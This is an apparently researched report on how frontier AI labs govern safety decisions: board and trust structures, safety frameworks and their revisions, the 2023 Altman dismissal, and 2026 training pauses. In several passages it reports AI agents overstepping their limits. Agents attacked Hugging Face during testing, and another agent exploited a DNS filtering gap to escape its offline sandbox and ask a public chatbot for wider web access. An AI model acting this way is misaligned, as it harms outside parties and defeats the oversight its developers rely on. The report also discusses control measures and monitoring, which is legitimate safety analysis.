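When OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. If a delay would cost either company $5 billion, Anthropic's directors could count the loss to shareholders as a reason against it, but OpenAI's would have to ignore it. They could still oppose the delay by arguing that the money would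 pay for safety research, so the rule limits the reasons they may give more than what they can decide.

The other important condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how the company develops and releases its models. The committee can require extra protective measures, and it can halt a release even when the model has met OpenAI's own safety thresholds. It doesn't need Altman's agreement to do so. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes decisions about safeguards after a group of staff has advised it. The committee can review those decisions, require reports from management, and have a decision reversed.

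Altman sat on the committee from May 2024, when OpenAI set it up, until that September. Its chair at the time of the 2025 agreement was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a director, so he can hear what the directors hear without being responsible for the company's profits.

The Foundation is less independent than its powers suggest, because its board and the company's board had almost the same members, including Altman, when the agreement took effect. If the company's directors had approved a dangerous release, most of the people with the power to replace them would have been those same directors. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Two directors can object, but they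 can't outvote the rest of a larger board. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation, so it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, while Anthropic's trustees have no such interest in their company.

The committee also has to know about a problem before it can act. Its clearest power is to stop a release, but OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The committee's right to require protective measures might well have covered the tests in which the attack began, but to use it, members would have needed to know in June what the agents were doing, which OpenAI's own engineers did not understand at that point.

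OpenAI could also try to change the conditions. In June 2026, before Altman postponed the flotation, a critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so it would struggle to change the agreement quietly.

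### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai can overrule Hassabis or replace him, and Alphabet's board can replace Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each, so together they can decide who sits on the board.

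In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's staff had learned this in April.

Whether DeepMind's failure to gain independence made it less safe depends on who is more cautious, Demis Hassabis or his superior at Google, Sundar Pichai. A superior can stop a reckless lab head but can also rush a careful one, and Pichai has sounded less worried about AI than Hassabis has. An independent DeepMind might have been freer to delay a release. It would also have needed its own funding, and OpenAI's history suggests that investors soon want influence in return.

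Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he controls around 60% of the votes, though he owns a much smaller share of the company. He can overrule Alexandr Wang on any release. The directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them. If he is determined, they can do little more than advise him and argue with him.

Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which he founded in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The company gave up that status in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's flotation in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. No separate trust or foundation chooses the directors at either company.

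### Is it better for founders to be in control?

The argument for founder control is that investors may push a lab to go faster than is safe. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic needs revenue to pay for these, and a delayed model brings in none. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price and also sell it computing power, so they gain as both shareholders and suppliers when it trains larger models. The non-voting Class N shares keep Anthropic's business partners from voting to advance that interest.

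On the day of the flotation, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders hold 50.1% of the voting rights, which makes business pressure easier to resist. When Amodei postponed the next model eleven days after the flotation, no group of other shareholders could have voted to stop him. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that the structure also makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. That matters if the buyer would care less about safety.

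Still, the same votes would protect Amodei if he were wrong. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Those shareholders could never win a vote because Zuckerberg controlled a majority. They may not have been right about every remedy, but they had noticed a problem that later proved expensive for Meta.

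Anthropic spreads control among seven people, which should be safer than leaving it to one, though a shared blind spot would weaken this protection, as it would among five labs. The seven are unlikely to make independent mistakes because they left OpenAI together, some of them have known each other for more than a decade, and two are siblings.

Their financial interests are also aligned. The seven own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but if their stakes are equal, the remaining fifth is still worth more than $4 billion to each of them. But UA.News reports that their votes will not shrink if their economic stake does, so they could one day sell most of their shares and still control the general vote. They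 would then lose much less than other investors if they made a mistake.

Founder control protects a company well from impatient investors but does little to guard against the founders' own errors. Anthropic is better protected against those errors than Meta because a separate trust chooses most of its directors. The size of that advantage depends on whether the trustees would use their power against people who may be able to overrule them.

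### What the companies had put in writing

A December 2025 evaluation compares more labs, but only on what they had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published their reasons and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores, so that others could check their judgement.

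Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Only three companies described board oversight of risk, and the other nine scored 10% or less on it. Anthropic was the only one with a clear additional oversight body, the role its trust is meant to fill. It also scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, a post that eight companies didn't mention. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who didn't make a decision check how their colleagues made it. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto on important steps such as pausing development.

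These scores rate what the companies' safety frameworks say, not how the companies behave. A company might have an active risk committee and leave it out of its framework, or describe one that never meets. Scoring also involves judgement, and standards from nuclear power may be demanding for an industry this young. But the companies could evidently have promised more by copying one another. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

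The formal structures have changed since then, most of all at Anthropic, where the founders gained their majority of the general vote when the company went public. xAI has become part of SpaceX. The attorneys general had imposed their conditions on OpenAI only weeks before the evaluation appeared, and the year they allowed for separating the two boards ended in October 2026.

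## How far do safety rules written in advance bind a leader?

Directors who want to stop a release usually have to confront the chief executive when he is most committed to it. A rule written months earlier could make that easier, because the lab would already have agreed what to do. Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and the steps it must take when a model shows them.

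### Deciding before the temptation arrives

Precommitment means setting a limit before anyone has a reason to break it. Suppose a chief executive decides in January, with no launch planned, that he will accept at most a 2% risk of serious harm from a release. In June a rival is about to launch, his staff estimate the risk from his own new model at 4%, and he now feels that 5% would be acceptable. He waits if the January limit still binds him, but releases the model if he can decide afresh.

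The limit stops the leader from changing how much risk he accepts, but it doesn't correct his estimate of the risk. If he persuades himself in June that the risk is 1%, he can release the model without breaking his rule. Committing in advance therefore works better against temptation than against overconfidence, unless someone else estimates the risk.

A rule also binds only if breaking it has consequences. If waiting would cost a lab $5 billion and breaking its promise would cost $1 billion in lost trust, a purely commercial leader would break it. Legal penalties add little to that loss. California can fine a large lab up to $1 million each time the lab violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A lab might also avoid a violation by amending the framework first.

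Some amendments are sensible, because people know less when they first write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger protections. A year later it treated the same ability as a prompt for further testing, because it had concluded that the level it first had in mind didn't justify those protections. Anthropic may well have been right, but a leader looking for an excuse could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

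### From a test to a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, applied from May 2025 to February 2026. One of its thresholds required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep most attackers from stealing the model's weights.

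Two people made the main decisions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Step | What Anthropic had to do | Who decided | What they could still judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of testing | Check whether a model was much more capable than the last one fully tested, or had gained six months of improvements | Staff, though the officer could order a full test anyway | How to compare the two models |
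| Capability test | Test the model without its safety training, as a thief might use it | Staff | Which threats to consider and which tests to run |
| Threshold | Treat the model as over the threshold unless a written report showed otherwise | Chief executive and officer | Whether an ambiguous result was good enough |
| Protection | Write a second report on whether the protections met the standard | Chief executive and officer | Whether the protections, or a temporary substitute, were adequate |
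| Release | Share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead | Chief executive and officer | Whether to release |

The strictest part required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was safely below. But the chief executive was one of the two people who decided whether the staff had shown enough. The board and the trust had a right to hear the decision before he acted on it, but he didn't need their consent for this step.

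That judgement became difficult early in 2026. Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, in a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It took the useful extra precaution of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it didn't rely on those assessments alone. Still, if the evidence was that subjective, one could argue that the rule called for treating the threshold as crossed.

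Anthropic had also broken its rules in small ways. After the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. The next version of the policy extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. The change may have improved the tests, but it also meant the company had responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

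### How the pause pledge changed

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't protect a dangerous model and temporary measures failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was the risk of theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these measures. The pledge was less definite for more dangerous models, because it referred to ASL-4 protections that Anthropic had not yet specified.

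Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this on 24 February, two weeks after the note about Opus 4.6. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic promises to do itself. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A lab's own commitments can fall well short of what it recommends for all developers. For models that could help experts create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses.

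Anthropic's reason was the danger of pausing alone, which would leave the least careful labs to set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
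- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a leader would be most tempted to neglect safety. Amodei estimates that American labs are usually only months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead.

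Critics reply that a conditional promise is very different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start if it had always intended one. The passage on pausing in version 2.2 supports them, since it made no exception for what rivals were doing. Anthropic itself now says it made its former commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same. The danger of racing was also well known in 2023, so it seems unlikely that only experience could have revealed the problem.

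The new version is stricter in one important respect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, a public assessment that Anthropic issues every three to six months, and then inform the board and the trust. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other labs' models already create much of the danger, both the board and the trust must approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto. The veto applies only if they make this argument openly in the report, because a chief executive who believed his model was safe wouldn't need the trustees' approval.

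Amodei also couldn't rewrite the policy alone. Under version 3.0, he and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Changing a rule this way is slower and more public than quietly ignoring it, but the rule still lasts only as long as the board supports it. Anthropic has amended the policy often since. Version 3.1 made it clearer that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

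Public goals have partly replaced fixed requirements. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own protections against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months before the deadline. A public deadline can evidently get work done, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. It had also described such goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one wouldn't oblige Amodei to hold back a model.

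The thresholds may still have some force. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The Techkoll article is AI-written and second-hand, so it is weak evidence for anything more specific.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and safety cases

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its standards depend on its rivals. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all write, grade and revise their own rules, and that one lab can lower its standards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. This refers to a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI said then that it would confirm the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and would announce the adjustment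 publicly.

These conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely, but standards could still slip gradually. Suppose the labs take turns adjusting, and each allows itself 10% more risk than its least careful rival. After eight adjustments the accepted risk has more than doubled, although no lab ever moved far from the others. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

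A safety case might leave less room for this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that the model can't do the dangerous thing, that controls would prevent harm if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three, arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its controls would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment.

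Listing the claims separately lets a critic attack the weakest one. But somebody still has to decide whether "somewhat likely" is good enough. If it means 60%, the controls would fail 40% of the time, and the case would depend mainly on the misalignment being very rare.

When a lab must finish its safety case also matters. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a company body must find the case adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level is generally released. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases come before frontier training. The earlier deadline would be a considerable improvement, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in training and internal evaluations, and their main model was never released.

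A deadline before training would also make the argument harder to support, because no finished model exists to test and the lab has to predict its abilities and behaviour from earlier models. The best evidence at that stage probably concerns the controls, such as whether staff can isolate the training run, see what the model is doing and shut it down. By November Altman was describing a less demanding deadline. He wanted labs to develop shared norms for evaluating models and testing their safety cases by the time the models are first used, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

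Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google decided in August 2026 to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. The team assesses the chemical, biological and nuclear risks of Google's Gemini models, among others (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). In principle, the team should find it easier to criticise the lab's models once it no longer works for the lab. However, the global affairs division handles relations with governments and has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, and critics fear that the team will lose both access and independence.

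### What the ratings found

Stelling and colleagues published their scores in December 2025, before version 3.0 came out, so Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, applies to an older policy. The new version might well lose points for specifying fewer protections in advance and gain some for outside review and the trust's veto.

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company hasn't defined how much risk is too much, its chief executive can't easily break the limit. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might work better as tools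 for improving a company's own practices than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

Across all the criteria, not only those on governance, a company that copied the best practice of its peers would score 54%.

### A limit for every lab

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a rule that would apply to all the labs. In September 2026 he argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI posted his essay on the same day as figures showing that its researchers got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

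On 22 November he went further, proposing common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone". He did not give a starting level or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One possible milestone is developing an alternative to reading a model's reasoning steps for signs of bad behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea.

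The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the cross-entropy loss.

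Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be and isn't proposing that range as the limit.

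A perplexity figure is harder to dispute than a test of whether a model could help a terrorist, and a lab can measure it during pretraining, before the model is ready to use. But Exame points out that labs use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A lab could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep improving the model afterwards. To stay within the limit, it would also have a reason to choose test data on which its model did badly, whereas labs usually want their models to do well on benchmarks. Pachocki wants several measures and common evaluation standards for such reasons.

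A shared limit would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. It would also fit Anthropic's promise to match competitors that contain catastrophic risk. Labs that have made conditional promises can all keep racing without breaking them while they wait for one another. If the shared limit had a starting date, they would know when to act together, provided they could check one another's compliance.

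A shared limit should also be harder to amend. A chief executive needs his board's support to loosen his own company's limit, but to escape a shared one he has to persuade his rivals to loosen it or openly abandon it. But every lab would gain commercially from a looser limit, so they might agree to relax it together. They could also all declare too early that they had reached the milestone, especially if they relied on the same flawed method for monitoring their models. A shared limit therefore removes one excuse for breaking a promise, but dealing with the others would require a judge outside the labs.

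In July 2026, Hassabis proposed such a judge: an American standards body, overseen by the federal government and modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator, that would design the tests itself. Labs would share new models with it 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

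This would take the choice of tests away from the labs, which Pachocki's proposal does not clearly do. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. One response would be to refuse the model access to the American market, but that would come after training and wouldn't necessarily stop the lab from using the model to build the next one.

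## Have these safeguards ever stopped a leader?

Until an outside judge of that kind exists, the main checks on a lab's leader are inside his own company. OpenAI's directors used theirs in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, and each held back a model. A safeguard has stopped a leader only if he wanted to carry on, so a pause in training that a chief executive chose because he thought it prudent does not count. In each case it therefore matters who raised the concern, who made the decision, whether the leader resisted, how long the decision lasted and what the company gave up.

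### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who directed strategy at a research centre on security and technology, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority of four. Three other directors had left earlier, and if they had stayed, a majority of the nine-member board would have required five votes.

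Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led the employees who complained about Altman. They objected to how he handled safety and the commercial side of the business, and some accused him of lying and abusive behaviour. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages at the board's request, with internal messages, documents and photographs. In it they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and of misleading senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. Sutskever also had a personal grievance, because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023. This doesn't make the dossier wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else check it.

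On 17 November the directors gave Altman five to ten minutes' notice. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Emmett Shear, whom the board soon appointed as chief executive, denied that disagreements had caused the removal. Newspapers later suggested other explanations, including Altman's alleged treatment of staff and a secret project on mathematical reasoning called Q*.

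The directors' stated reason concerned Altman's honesty, not a particular model. They had not tried to block a launch he wanted, so the case shows more about whether a board can remove a chief executive than about whether it can stop a release. Still, directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them have little chance of recognising a dangerous release when he proposes one.

### Five days

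Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, resigned the day Altman was dismissed. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and had received little notice, soon wanted Altman back, and so did several investment firms. One of them, Thrive Capital, was leading a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal at risk. By 18 November the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but they missed the deadline to do so.

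Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters on 19 November to negotiate, with Satya Nadella of Microsoft as mediator. The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she now intended to rehire Altman, although she had helped bring the complaints. The board replaced her with Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It had also approached Dario Amodei, who refused to negotiate a deal that could have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Microsoft then offered Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and others a new AI research team of their own.

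By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, with a new board of the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

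The directors did keep Altman and Brockman off the board at first, and they got Altman to agree to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board with three new directors. According to the *New Yorker*, many employees and executives had expected a written report, but none came out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lawyers thought the complaints were false, or true but not serious enough to require his removal.

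The board had formal control of the company, but it lost mainly because the staff could leave it with no company to run. Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit believable, since they could move together and carry on with much the same work. Even if the directors had kept Altman out of OpenAI, he might have built the same technology at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority over him. A director who believed everything in the dossier could still have decided that this was worse than taking him back.

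The board weakened its position by explaining so little. It had 70 pages of evidence but gave only one vague sentence to employees who knew the chief executive. It is hard to say whether publishing more would have changed the result, since the staff had money at stake. Naming examples might also have exposed the people who had complained. Toner has since said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. If she is right, the 97% figure overstates how many of them really wanted him back.

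### What came out later

In May 2024 Toner gave the fullest account of the board's reasons. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had told the board about "psychological abuse" by Altman and provided screenshots. Toner lost her seat in the dispute, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits the board's statement about candour and the *New Yorker*'s description of the dossier.

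More evidence emerged through *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk first sued in February 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. In April 2025 twelve former employees argued in a brief to the court that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees promise never to criticise the company. This was one person's accusation and had not been tested under cross-examination.

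Musk also tried to use the court as a check on Altman. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, he asked it to remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Musk had obvious interests of his own, since he runs a competing lab and had proposed taking control of OpenAI in 2018, which the other founders rejected. OpenAI countersued, claiming that he was acting in bad faith to slow it down. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

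On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had behaved properly. A victory for Musk wouldn't have fully settled the board's case either, because his claims were about OpenAI's founding promises, not what Altman told the directors in 2023.

### The decisions of 2026

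No company has announced that a board or committee forced any of the following decisions on a chief executive.

| Decision | What prompted it | Who decided, on the public record | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cybersecurity skills | OpenAI, writing as "we" | Training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run on 28 August |
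| OpenAI releases Astra with limited cyber features (3 September) | Astra's Critical rating | OpenAI, writing as "we" | Access widened in stages |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI, writing as "we" | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Researchers' concerns | OpenAI, with a statement from its head of safety systems | A newer version, Astra 6.2, was out by late November |
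| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and some training environments (August) | Breaches during its own tests | Anthropic | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic postpones its next model (30 November) | No particular incident | Amodei announced it | Pretraining to start in January at the earliest |

### The August pause

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first made an emergency stop to work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause was an additional measure and covered reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause was only partial,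 since smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. It did say that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this is a continuing expense.

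The document doesn't say who made the decision. Pachocki, by now chief scientist, spoke to reporters about the changes and described "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). His briefing suggests that senior management supported the pause, but he may have proposed it, agreed to it or only explained it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company allocates responsibility for managing risk, but even a precise allocation wouldn't show who made the decision in August.

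OpenAI's written rules probably played some part in slowing Astra. When the company announced on 7 August that the model might reach the Critical level, it said that its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It informed the White House voluntarily. Axios thought OpenAI could be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber abilities. But OpenAI had learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents had attacked another company, so Altman would have had strong reasons to slow down even without the rule.

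OpenAI had also stopped a model earlier that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the usual tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and designed new tests around the failures. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore stop a model when staff noticed and understood a problem, even while it was missing a much larger one.

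### Releasing Astra

In Astra's case, management decided to go ahead with the release, but the safeguards affected its terms. OpenAI restricted the advanced cybersecurity features at first and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also had other protections in case the model failed to refuse.

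According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model like Astra has to pass a set of alignment tests before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before it becomes widely available to staff as a coding agent. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. These rules can slow down an impatient manager without a confrontation, as long as the people running the tests can report a failure honestly and nobody can approve the model anyway.

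OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release since 2024, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported. But OpenAI does not mention the committee in *Pacing model development* or *Path to Astra*, and in both it gives the company's conclusions as what "we" believe, so it is unclear from them who agreed that the safeguards were good enough. The committee may well have examined Astra thoroughly and approved it. It may also have asked for some of the limits on cyber features, which would be a real achievement. Without an account of its work, outsiders can't tell whether the committee was demanding or simply accepted management's view.

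On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of what its alignment tests could establish. It explained that finding no failures in these tests did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings. That caveat would have been most useful to whoever approved the release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they had heard it when they made the decision.

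### The September pause

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a recent all-staff meeting. Siddiqui connected the change of mood with resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. If that is right, pressure from current and former staff may have influenced Altman, but he was hardly resisting a slowdown.

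Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had another reason to stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was asked to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which computers use to look up web addresses, and used the gap to send messages to a public chatbot. After a test question got a reply, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from the task, and four asked how to get further access to the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

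The incident also tested the rules OpenAI had announced in August. Under those rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rules made doubt a reason to stop, which was a considerable improvement on June, when the staff on call had looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue. In September the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after someone had acknowledged the alert, which was five times as long as the rule allowed if the alert belonged to the most serious category. The rule was only a month old and the harm seems to have been slight, but staff who hesitate to stop a training run during a small incident may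 also hesitate during a larger one.

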